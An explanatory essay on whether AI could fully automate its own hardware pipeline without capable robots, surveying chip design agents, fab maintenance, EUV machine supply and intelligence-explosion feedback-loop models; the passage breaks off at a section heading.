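# Does fully automating AI hardware production require capable robots, and would such robots amount to AGI?

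## The two claims and what they depend on

Training and operating a large artificial intelligence (AI) model takes many thousands of specialised chips. To make and run those chips, people mine quartz, refine silicon, build and service factory equipment, put up datacentres and connect them to power. This chain, from raw materials to running AI computers, is the hardware pipeline.

Forecasters study the pipeline because growth in computing power has driven much of recent AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists hardware production and energy among the reasons this growth might not last. If AI systems could run the pipeline themselves, hardware production might limit growth less, and AI development would depend much less on the people who now do the work.

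The first claim is that AI cannot take over the whole pipeline without capable robots, meaning robots that can do most of the manual tasks people do, in places not set up for robots, at usable speed and reliability. The second claim is that if training AI models on very large amounts of video produced such robots, the result would already be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks.

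The argument for the first claim:

1. Under full automation, the pipeline keeps producing with no human work, mental or manual.
2. Most stages of the pipeline include manual work.
3. Fixed, special-purpose machines cannot take over all of that manual work, because some of it varies too much from one job to the next.
4. Only capable robots could do what remains.
5. So full automation of the pipeline requires capable robots.

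And for the second:

1. Suppose that scaling up training on video produces capable robots.
2. The model controlling such a robot would have to perceive, plan, follow instructions and recover from mistakes across a very wide range of tasks.
3. A system that matches people across a very wide range of tasks is AGI.
4. So the model would already be AGI.

Together, though not separately, the two arguments imply that if capable robots come from video training, AI cannot fully automate its own hardware supply before AGI exists. If engineers develop capable robots another way, for instance through practice in simulation, it remains open whether AGI must come first.

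The two claims have no single founding text, and a person can hold one without the other. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper, comes near the first. It says AGI would need robot bodies to transform the economy, and that the body and the AI driving it would together have to cost less than $25 an hour. But it covers human labour in general, of which chip factories are a small part. On the second claim, a forum post, *What is your opinion on general robotics*, proposed training a model on all available video of people handling things and then refining it by reinforcement learning, which is practice by trial and reward. The roboticist Eric Jang, in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024), expected "disembodied AGI and robotic AGI" at roughly the same time, on the premise that language models and robots pose the same engineering problems. His forecast is only about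 timing, and two separate systems could arrive in the same year.

### From quartz to datacentre

Chip production starts with design. Engineers decide what a chip must do, plan its architecture and check the design on a test bench, and they do nearly all of this at a computer. The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* attributes about half of the supply chain's value added to design, although design needs little physical capital compared with the other stages.

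IEEE Spectrum's *The Long Strange Trip from Silica to Smartphone* traces the material for a phone processor over some 30,000 kilometres. An AI chip goes through much the same steps except the last. The route starts at a quartz mine in north-west Spain. At a plant an hour away by truck, electric-arc furnaces heat the quartz with wood chips to between 1,500 and 2,000 °C. Carbon from the wood removes the oxygen from the quartz, leaving silicon that is about 98 percent pure.

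A microprocessor needs silicon at least 99.9999999 percent pure. Wacker Chemie, in the German town of Burghausen, converts raw silicon into liquid trichlorosilane, distils it, and reacts it with hydrogen at 1,150 °C so that pure silicon builds up in thick rods. A wafer plant, such as GlobalWafers' in Sherman, Texas, then melts the silicon, dips in a seed crystal and slowly pulls it upwards while turning it. This grows a single crystal 300 millimetres across and several metres tall, which saws cut into wafers less than a millimetre thick. *RAMageddon* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2026) attributes the industry's slow response to the AI boom to the precision of this chemistry and physics.

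The next stage is the fab, a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. At Fab 18 in Tainan, owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, each wafer spends months passing between machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, bombard the surface with ions, lay down films and etch them away. One EUV machine can cost more than $300 million. CSIS's *The Lifecycle of a Semiconductor Chip* explains that makers also add chosen impurities to the purified silicon to change how it conducts electricity, a step called doping. A packaging plant, such as IEEE Spectrum's example in Penang, Malaysia, then cuts the wafer into chips and solders each one into a protective package.

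The phone processor goes to a Foxconn assembly plant near Bengaluru with on-site dormitories for 30,000 workers. An AI chip instead goes into a server, which is installed in a datacentre with its own heavy power supply and cooling. Crews have to build, wire and maintain the datacentre.

At each stage the human work divides roughly like this:

| Stage | Mental work | Manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Architecture, layout, verification | Very little until test chips come back |
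| Manufacturing equipment | Research, machine design, software | Assembling, installing and servicing the machines |
| Quartz, silicon and wafers | Process control, quality analysis | Mining, haulage, furnace upkeep, handling of heavy material |
| Fabrication | Process recipes, scheduling, fault analysis | Installing tools, cleaning, replacing parts, repair |
| Packaging and assembly | Package design, test programs | Loading machines, fitting components, repair |
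| Power supply and datacentres | Site planning, electrical and cooling design, monitoring | Groundwork, wiring, pipework, mounting servers, swapping failed parts |

Premise 2 of the first argument is therefore hard to dispute, but premise 3 is contested. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, regards specialist robots, which each do one task at one station, as mostly a solved problem, since factories have used them for many years with hard-coded instructions. Engineers still lack generalist robots that can move between jobs and cope with unstructured work. *Toward deep automation* argues against the idea that humanoid robots will simply replace people in factories, and predicts that machines will make more machines without large numbers of robots doing the building. If engineers redesigned every stage around specialised equipment, there might be very little manual work left for a capable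 robot. The first claim is true only if some of that work would remain.

### Three feedback loops

Forecasters want to know who or what will produce AI hardware because AI could speed up its own development by automating that production. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops and estimates how long each takes.

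In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other non-hardware parts of AI, and the improved AI does the next round of research. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although some refinements after training take much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run better AI, which designs still better chips. The central example is AI doing all the cognitive research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines. The delay in this loop is many months, because fabs can start printing a new design within weeks but take far longer to print enough chips to matter. One rough estimate of how long it takes to make as many chips as already exist uses the growth of NVIDIA's AI chip revenue, which had doubled about every 12 months.

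In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, the factories make more chips, and the chips run more AI, which builds more factories. Building a fab takes years, and longer if that includes building the machines that make the machines that make EUV equipment.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in that order. Software comes first because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own workflows. Chip research comes next because it requires physical experiments and specialised knowledge that passes from master to apprentice outside those companies. Chip production comes last because it involves physical tasks across the whole supply chain and would need advanced robotics, an area of AI where they describe progress as relatively slow.

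This supports the first claim less than it may seem to. The paper includes robots in its central example of the production loop, so it assumes the loop's dependence on robotics rather than testing it. Its chip technology loop is virtual only because it is defined to cover just the cognitive work. People still have to run the physical experiments and install the new machines, and without people, that loop would also need robots to do this work.

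The delays also limit how sudden any acceleration could be. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that if a feedback loop's generation time, the time it takes to go around once, can never fall below some fixed minimum, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each round. Capability could still grow faster than exponentially. In chip production, most of the delay comes from construction and equipment, so the loop's speed depends on how much anyone can shorten those delays.

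### Full automation and acceleration

Production is fully automated only if no stage needs human labour. A pipeline that still needs a technician to reach behind a pump and replace a seal does not qualify. Acceleration is a weaker standard, which requires only that AI speed up a pipeline that still employs people. If machines did 90 percent of the labour in a fab, the same workforce could staff ten fabs, provided that equipment, materials and power kept up. Output could then rise tenfold without full automation.

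Economists who model AI progress make a similar distinction. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, even if companies still employ the researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. They define self-sustaining acceleration as the point when AI is enough to speed up its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. This definition holds the human workforce constant but does not remove it.

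Their basic condition for acceleration can be written in one line. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which A improves, and C the capability of AI systems. An elasticity ε(Y, X) is the percentage change in Y when X rises by one percent. Progress in algorithms accelerates when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and it is usually well below one because ideas become harder to find. The product after it measures AI's contribution, because better algorithms raise capability and greater capability speeds up research. The condition does not require the number of human workers to reach zero. Using a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues found that a one-unit gain in capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to meet the condition, while the estimate for the period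 since coding agents appeared is around 9 percent. They concluded that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) added other sectors and the money that higher output makes available for research. In its simulation, full automation of software research with only 5 percent automation elsewhere produced a singularity, meaning growth without limit in the model, within six years. Ord's result about minimum generation times and the simplicity of the simulation are reasons not to treat the six years as a real-world forecast, but the simulation does show that a model of explosive growth may need very little physical automation.

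The strength of the first claim depends on whether a forecaster means full automation or acceleration. It is plausible that full automation requires capable robots, and anyone who disputes this has to explain how specialised machines would handle the last repairs and installations. The claim looks doubtful for acceleration, since people can do the remaining physical work for as long as they are available and willing. The difference is greatest in the extreme case of what the forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, an AI population that could survive and grow if every human were gone.

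Chips are also only part of the physical economy. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) extends the production loop to robot factories that build more robot factories.

### How a model controls a robot

The second claim is about the software that controls a robot. Researchers call this software a policy, and it turns what the robot senses into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ consists of camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's readings of its own body at time t. The policy π gives a probability for each possible short sequence of actions Aₜ.

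A vision-language-action model is a policy of this kind that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers take a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data, so that it can apply what it learned from the web to physical tasks. The first, RT-2, appeared less than four years ago, and newer systems can clean homes that were not in their training data.

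A world model predicts what will happen next, often given an action. For example, it might predict what the camera will show if the gripper closes now. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) distinguishes world-action models, which predict the future and the action together, from policies that react to the current scene without forecasting. One reason for the interest in video is that models can learn prediction from it. Footage of someone pouring coffee shows how the liquid and cup behave, even though it contains no motor commands.

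A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its data, size or computing power. A common form is error = E + B/D^β, where D is the amount of data, E is the error that no amount of data removes, and B and β are constants fitted to experiments. With β at 0.3, ten times as much data halves the removable part of the error. Researchers use such curves to predict how much a larger training run will improve a model before paying for it. A curve for prediction error on video does not directly predict finished repairs, and the second claim's opening supposition depends on better video prediction leading to more of them.

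The third premise depends on whether the definition of AGI includes physical work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, while *Physical AI* (2026) sets the goal of a "physical AGI" that acts effectively across tasks, environments and robot bodies.

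## Chip design: the stage that needs the fewest hands

Engineers design chips almost entirely on computers, so AI could take over this stage without robots if it were good enough at the mental work. AI agents can already turn a short written brief into the layout of a simple processor. But people still manufacture and test the chips, and the research that improves each generation of chips depends on physical experiments.

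### From a written brief to a working chip

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an experiment that covered most steps of the design process. The researchers gave an AI agent built by their company, Verkor, a 219-word brief for a small processor, and within twelve hours it had produced several complete layouts. The processor, VerCore, uses RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can carry out.

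Design starts with a specification, which sets out what the chip must do and the requirements for its speed, size and power use. People wrote the specification for VerCore, and small details in it mattered. For example, it limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction to 1.5. Without that limit, the agent sometimes designed a processor that handled some instructions significantly worse.

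Engineers then describe the chip's logic in a language such as Verilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) code specifies how data moves through the circuit on each clock tick. The agent drafted a design document, reviewed it and wrote all the Verilog. Verilog describes parts that operate at the same time, but the agent sometimes treated it like ordinary software, whose lines run in order. It once assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit, and corrected this only after the design tools reported the actual timing.

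Verification, which checks that the logic does what the specification requires, often takes more than half of a design budget. Fixing a bug after release means manufacturing the chip again, whereas software can be patched. *QiMeng* (2025), a survey of automated processor design, puts the accuracy that Intel's Pentium 4 needed in functional verification at 99.9999999999 percent. Verkor's agent ran test programs on its own design and on Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator, and traced each mismatch to its cause. In one case the processor was executing an instruction that it should have discarded after a jump. This method works well for RISC-V because engineers already have a simulator they trust, but a new kind of chip may have no such reference.

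To produce the physical layout, software converts the logic into gates, places them on the chip and routes the wires between them. Engineers keep revising the design until every signal arrives within one clock cycle. The agent ran open-source layout tools, read their timing reports and rewrote the logic in response. VerCore reached 1.48 GHz against a target of 1.6 GHz, and its benchmark score is roughly that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011.

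Before tape-out, when a company sends the finished layout to the factory, engineers run a last set of checks called sign-off, partly to confirm that the factory can make the layout. Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software, describes an agent launched in March 2026 that coordinates tools from RTL to sign-off. VerCore has not gone through sign-off for a real factory. Krishna and colleagues used ASAP7, a mock 7-nanometre process that researchers created for academic work, so no factory could make the layout as it stands. Tom's Hardware reported that Verkor had checked the processor only in simulation.

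If a design reaches the factory, the first chips come back to a laboratory for testing, which is the first step in the design process where manual work is hard to avoid. Engineers mount the chips on circuit boards, connect power and instruments, and find out where the chips behave differently from the simulation. AI can write the test programs and interpret the measurements, but people do the mounting, probing and rewiring.

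### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Google's AlphaChip automated one part of layout, the placement of large blocks such as memories. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that their model, trained by reinforcement learning, produced placements within six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts. Google used it on its AI accelerators, called TPUs. Goldie recalled in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that the TPU engineers were very sceptical at first. She and Mirhoseini had started from the wire-length estimate that academic papers report, and they needed years of work with the TPU team to get from there to a manufactured product.

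Other researchers disputed the results. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method as closely as they could and found that older techniques, including a commercial placement tool, often did as well or better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the replication had left out the model's pre-training and used far less computing power. The two sides disagree about whether reinforcement learning beats the alternatives, but neither doubts that software can place blocks well enough for a working chip. Commercial tools had done so for years before AlphaChip.

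### Agents that handle the whole design

A language model helped design a real chip before the current agents existed. NYU Tandon announced in *From "Chip Chat" to "Chip In Hand"* that its researchers had manufactured the first microchip designed through conversations with such a model. Newer systems attempt more of the process with less conversation. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) divides the work among separate agents for verification, layout and fitting the design into a standard test chip.

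Engineers were still closely involved in much of the 2025 work. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) used agents to break two simple processors into components, write the code and test it. Engineers gave guidance, mainly during debugging and the conversion of the code into logic gates. Each processor took about a million tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Mohammed loaded one of the processors onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure after manufacture, which allows a design to be tested on real hardware without the cost of making a new chip.

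Two months after VerCore, Verkor reported a much harder task. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how an updated agent designed an accelerator based on TurboQuant, a method Google published in 2025 for compressing the memory that a language model uses while writing. Verkor knew of no existing hardware for the method. People chose the target FPGA, the clock rate and the number format, suggested how the accelerator should connect to the rest of the system, and supplied a software version of the method. Over 80 hours, the agent worked out the architecture, wrote and verified the logic, and produced an FPGA layout with 5,129 arithmetic units. It also found and fixed an error in its circuit for calculating exponentials.

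The test of the complete system ran all 36 layers of a language model, but with a context of only 64 tokens, because Verkor had few simulation servers. Nobody manufactured the design as a dedicated chip, and its stated size on a TSMC process is an estimate. Krishna and colleagues describe human review as the main bottleneck, and their only remedy so far is to have designers settle the key constraints before the agent starts.

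Architect Labs, a start-up, has a similar design running on physical hardware. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie reports that the company's AI system wrote the logic, tests, firmware and drivers for an accelerator in under two weeks. The design is still a prototype, but it now runs a language-model architecture on an FPGA. The Finnish electronics magazine ETN noted in *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?* that the company had not said where people still make the decisive choices. ETN also expects conventional design software to keep doing the heavy technical work, with AI operating it in place of an engineer.

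Investors are betting that this can scale up. Architect Labs raised $24 million in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). ChipAgents, which makes agents for chip designers, has raised $74 million, and its backers include the chipmakers Micron and MediaTek (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *ChipAgents secures $50M in funding to accelerate agentic chip design*). Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation by January 2026 and had fewer than ten employees, according to Jon Peddie Research.

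These sums measure expectations, and money can only partly solve the start-ups' lack of design data. Chip companies keep most real chip designs private, as 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, points out. Start-ups that want to sell their own chips may find the data especially hard to get, because the companies that hold it see them as competitors. This lack of data could delay automation for years, and robots would not help with it.

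### AI in a commercial accelerator

The best evidence from a large commercial chip comes from OpenAI's Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and Broadcom had taken the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that OpenAI's models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". TSMC makes the chip (Fortune, 2026).

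The nine-month figure depends on when the project is counted as starting. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, counted about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024, to tape-out in November 2025. A company timeline that ServeTheHome (2026) saw at the Hot Chips conference puts the architecture concept in late 2024. By any of these counts, the project was fast for a first chip. But OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and close work between its own software and hardware teams, and it has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of AI. Tom's Hardware considered it unclear how extensively the companies had used AI.

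OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance reduced the area of the chip's vector units by 8 percent and of its matrix engine by 10 percent, and also improved timing and power. It did not give the operating conditions behind the comparison. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, OpenAI's president says that engineers gave the models components that people had already optimised, and that the models found further savings that would have taken human designers weeks.

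So a chip designed by people has been manufactured with changes made by AI. Jalapeño is not yet in volume production. OpenAI had engineering samples running in its lab by June 2026 and plans a first deployment by the end of the year, while Shan and colleagues expect most of the output in late 2027. A second version, with about 25 percent better performance per watt, was already in the fab in August.

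### Where experiments enter

Even if AI had completed Jalapeño's design in a day, large-scale production would still have started more than a year after tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. A serious bug can also mean paying for new masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. Krishna and colleagues estimate that one set costs more than $30 million for TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

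Chip design also works within limits set by the manufacturing process, and improving that process requires separate research. Foundries and equipment makers try new materials, patterns and machine settings on test wafers. Simulation can narrow the options, but it cannot reliably predict how a new film will grow across a whole wafer or how many defects it will contain. Staff therefore process the wafers, cut samples to examine under electron microscopes, and measure the transistors electrically.

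Only some of this work needs capable robots. If an experiment just changes the temperature or gas flow on an existing machine, an AI system could send the new settings and automated equipment could process the wafer. It is much harder to automate fitting a prototype part, rebuilding a vacuum chamber or assembling the first machine of a new type. These tasks change with each idea, so a fixed machine built for one experiment would often be useless for the next.

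Davidson and colleagues accept that these experiments are physical, but their chip technology loop covers only the cognitive work, so they say that an intelligence explosion driven by software and chip technology would not require physical automation. In their appendix, they distinguish chip design, which can often go straight to the factory, from ASML's research, which leads to machines that someone must build and install. They add that basic materials science can take much longer still, though they think it drives only a small part of progress.

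The definition holds for chip design because a finished design is a computer file. It holds for process research only while people run the experiments that AI chooses in the laboratory, though a foundry could hire more technicians as AI proposed more experiments.

### How much could better chip technology add?

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could raise effective compute by about six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, before reaching physical limits. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently AI uses it. About two of the six orders of magnitude would come from improving the current type of chip. Achieving all six would require technology close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer needs to erase one bit of information.

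A physical limit shows how much improvement is possible but doesn't show that anyone can build devices that reach it. The last four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, lie beyond current chip technology, where researchers would depend most on new materials and laboratory work. For comparison, *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by researchers from universities and chip companies, sets a goal of a thousandfold gain in AI efficiency over ten years, or three orders of magnitude. Some of that gain would come from better AI models.

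The second estimate is a probability of about 65 percent that the chip technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. This requires that doubling the research effort more than double chip performance. The better chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time than the last. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of all hardware research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, far above the threshold of one.

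The historical figure, however, covers laboratories, equipment and test wafers as well as thinking. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that counting only cognitive work would lower it, as would getting closer to physical limits, but they still think more than one doubling is likely. A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows what this depends on. Let research input be

R = C^s × P^(1−s),

where C is cognitive work, P is physical experimentation and s, between 0 and 1, is the weight of cognitive work. If P stays fixed, doubling C produces 5s doublings of performance. The loop then accelerates only if s is above 0.2. If the historical five doublings fell to two as chips approached their limits, s would have to be above 0.5.

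Nobody has measured s well, and the formula may overstate the effect of extra cognitive work because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. If researchers have already learned all they can from the available wafers, more thinking adds very little until more wafers arrive. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough, and the 65 percent figure also leaves out human obstacles such as regulation. It is best treated as an informed guess, since the loop has never run without people.

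Automating design alone, with the manufacturing process unchanged, would probably yield much less than six orders of magnitude. A 10 percent cut in area, like the one OpenAI reported for its matrix engine, makes room for about 11 percent more of the same circuitry. A hundredfold gain would take about 44 such cuts, each harder to find than the last. New architectures can bring larger gains. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, although OpenAI supplied the figures and Jalapeño has newer memory.

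The more certain benefit is speed. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna and colleagues, whose company sells the technology, predict that teams using such agents will take the most complex chips to tape-out in 3 to 6 months, compared with 18 to 36 months now. If they are right, companies could update their chips more often and design them for uses that are now too small to justify the cost, but every new design would still have to wait for capacity at a fab.

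## Chip fabrication: what people still do in an automated factory

In a leading-edge fab, machines carry, process and measure the wafers, and people hardly touch them. But people still service and repair the machines, install new ones and build the fabs. Robots that took over this work might add little to the world's chip output, but no fab could run for long if the work stopped.

### How wafers move through the fab

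Wafers travel in sealed plastic boxes called front-opening unified pods, or FOUPs, which protect them from dust. Small vehicles on ceiling rails pick up a pod, carry it to the next machine and lower it onto a loading port. The machine opens the pod, and a robot arm inside lifts out one wafer at a time and places it in the chamber. A program called the manufacturing execution system tracks every pod and sets its next destination.

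Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps, or more than a thousand counting every cleaning and measurement. The wafer returns many times to the same kinds of machine because the fab builds the chip layer by layer. None of this takes a capable robot, because the arm inside the machine repeats a few movements millions of times in a space that engineers designed around it. People would only bring in dust. At the newest fabs of Intel, Samsung and TSMC, people are barely present in the cleanroom, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*.

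AI could also take over more of the fab's mental work, such as scheduling, spotting faults in sensor data and working out why chips fail. *From Hype to Impact* (2025), a white paper from the chip industry trade association SEMI, predicts that AI will raise yield (the share of chips that work) and machine uptime by up to 20 percent if manufacturers can overcome the common problems of adopting it. A 20 percent improvement would raise a fab's yield from 70 to 84 percent, giving it a fifth more working chips from the same wafers without new robots. Yield gains soon run out, however, because yield cannot exceed 100 percent.

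### Maintenance, repair, installation and construction

The machines that process wafers wear out and get dirty. In an etching machine, for example, residue builds up on the chamber walls until flakes could fall on the wafers. A technician then shuts the machine down, opens the chamber, cleans it, replaces worn parts and the O-rings that seal it, closes it again and checks for leaks. AI can pick the best time for this work and correct some faults by changing a setting, but someone still has to replace a worn seal.

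Small parts are difficult for robots. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, gave fitting an O-ring and driving a screw as examples of tasks that are still a significant challenge. He put the human hand at 23 degrees of freedom, meaning 23 independent ways of moving, and most robot hands have fewer. Better hands may not be enough, since roboticists disagree about whether bodies or control software hold robots back more, a dispute that also comes up in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

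Unplanned repairs vary more than planned maintenance. A technician may have to work out which part has failed, remove others to reach it and free a stuck bolt, often relying on experience that isn't in any manual. Installation also brings one-off problems, because each machine has to connect to a particular building's gas, water, power and exhaust lines. Before any machines can be installed, construction crews have to pour the concrete, put up the steel and build the cleanroom.

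Specialised robots have begun to do some of the maintenance. *Robotic Collaboration Launched for Maintenance in Chip Production* (Yellig, 2024) reported that Lam Research, which makes wafer-processing equipment, introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. Dextro is a "cobot", a robot that works alongside people. According to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*, it performs critical maintenance at several fabs, and Lam claims it is more precise than any person could be.

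Dextro is evidence against the first claim's third premise, that special-purpose machines cannot take over all the varied manual work. If every equipment maker designed its machines for robotic servicing, planned maintenance might need very few people. But Dextro works only on Lam's equipment, and a fab has hundreds or thousands of machines from many companies. Cobots also rely on human direction, so Semiconductor Engineering does not regard them as a replacement for staff. Nobody has yet shown a set of specialised robots that could handle faults their designers did not foresee.

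Humanoid robots have so far entered fabs because many older plants can't use overhead transport. Their ceilings are too low, as KUKA's *Automation breathes new production life into old chip making fabs* (2023) explains, and KUKA sells them wheeled robots with arms that carry wafer boxes and load machines. The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics plans to put more than 100 humanoids into its older plants over the next few years. It has shown one loading a wafer carrier into a machine, a job that overhead vehicles have long done in newer fabs. A growing number of humanoids in chip factories may therefore mean only that older fabs are automating work that newer ones already have.

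### A Samsung engineer's estimate

John Coleman develops AI models for manufacturing at a Samsung fab in the United States. In *John Coleman's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, he asked how much AGI would speed up chip production if it arrived tomorrow. He defines AGI as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. This definition leaves out physical work, so he considers separately what humanoid robots would add.

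He starts from SEMI's forecast that capacity for advanced chips (those made with processes of 7 nanometres or below) will grow by 14 percent a year. With AGI, he expects 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year over the next two to three years, even if humanoid robots arrive as well. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7 percent to between 8.4 and 9.1 percent. In both cases he raises the growth rate by 20 to 30 percent, which is a much smaller change than making 20 to 30 percent more chips.

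If advanced capacity starts at 100, these rates lead to the following totals:

| Annual growth | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (baseline) | 148 | 371 |
| 16.8% | 159 | 473 |
| 18.2% | 165 | 532 |

After three years, the world would have about 8 to 11 percent more advanced capacity than under the baseline. If the same uplift lasted ten years, the advantage would be 27 to 44 percent, though the ten-year column extends Coleman's rates well beyond the period he chose.

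Coleman calls the 20 to 30 percent uplift a guess based on his own experience and his reading about how long fabs take to expand. He is 70 to 80 percent confident in his account of the bottlenecks, so that account deserves more weight than the uplift figure.

Coleman's number also leaves out gains in yield, which he works on and lists among the things AGI could improve most. The industry usually measures capacity in wafers, and a higher yield produces more working chips from the same number of wafers. If AI raised yield by close to SEMI's 20 percent, the gain in working chips would exceed the 8 to 11 percent that his growth rates add in three years.

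### The supply of lithography machines

Coleman identifies the supply of EUV machines, which only ASML makes, as the main bottleneck. Each machine weighs about 180 tons. He estimates that assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including set-up inside the fab, and that customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. AI could plan this work better, but specialist suppliers would still have to grind the optics and expand their own factories. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

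Coleman puts the output of EUV machines at about 65 per quarter in some places and about 65 per year in others. The yearly figure is correct. ASML's *Financial performance* lists sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer detail, and the rest were the standard low-NA type. On a July investor call, ASML (2026) said it expected to ship around 65 low-NA machines this year.

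That is an increase of almost half in one year. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) planned to add 30 percent to its low-NA capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. If both increases happen, capacity will reach about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October, ASML expected that even this would not meet demand and was looking for ways to expand further in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

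These plans suggest the bottleneck is less rigid than it looked. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, discussed ASML as the biggest constraint on AI computing power by 2030. According to the investment platform Longport, he put production at about 70 EUV machines a year and expected it to barely exceed 100 by the end of the decade. ASML might now pass 100 in 2028.

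The planned increase for 2027 is also about as large as the effect Coleman expects from AGI. If a given number of new EUV machines each year lets advanced capacity grow by 14 percent, 30 percent more machines a year would at first raise growth to about 18 percent, Coleman's upper figure. This comparison is rough because SEMI may already have assumed more machines, and memory chip makers buy many of them. Even so, strong demand has led ASML to plan an expansion of this size without AGI or humanoid robots.

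Fabs can also process more wafers with each machine. ASML's next low-NA model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. The company also sells upgrades for machines customers already own. Tom's Hardware notes that such upgrades add capacity considerably faster than new machines or fabs, although the gain depends on how many exposures each wafer needs and on the fab's other equipment.

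Coleman says he would change his mind if AGI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML currently plans for only 110, and those plans depend on people. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, credited this year's higher output to ASML's suppliers, its manufacturing and its field installation teams.

### Wafer runs, curing and burn-in

A new manufacturing process starts with a low yield. To raise it, engineers run wafers through the whole process, look for the causes of defects, change the settings and repeat. According to Coleman, this has historically taken leading-edge fabs one to two years, and a single run can take months. Simulation cannot replace the runs because nobody fully understands how the steps interact. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day.

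A simple formula shows how much faster thinking could help. If engineers need n rounds, and each round takes w months to process the wafers and a months to analyse them, the total time is

T = n × (w + a).

Suppose that in each round the wafers take three months (w) and the analysis takes one month (a), and that five rounds are needed (n), so the work takes 20 months. These numbers are only for illustration, and real fabs run many batches at once. AI that did the analysis ten times as fast would shorten each round to 3.1 months and the total to 15.5. If the AI also learned enough from each round to need only three, the total would fall to 9.3 months. Faster analysis doesn't shorten the time the wafers take, so most of the further gain would have to come from choosing better experiments. Coleman accepts that AGI could learn much more from each round, but he doesn't estimate how many rounds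 this would save.

Other delays come from materials and machines. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. Engineers run new equipment for weeks or months to find faults that appear only with time, a test known as burn-in. Coleman estimates that building a fab takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and thinks better planning by AGI could save three to six months.

These unavoidable delays limit how soon new capacity arrives, but not how much arrives at once. Concrete takes a month to harden whether a company builds one fab or ten, and ten teams can assemble ten EUV machines in the time one team needs to assemble one. The delays therefore explain why growth would respond slowly to AGI, but not why it would stay low for a decade, unless trained people, parts or money also remained scarce.

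### Why humanoid robots would add little at first

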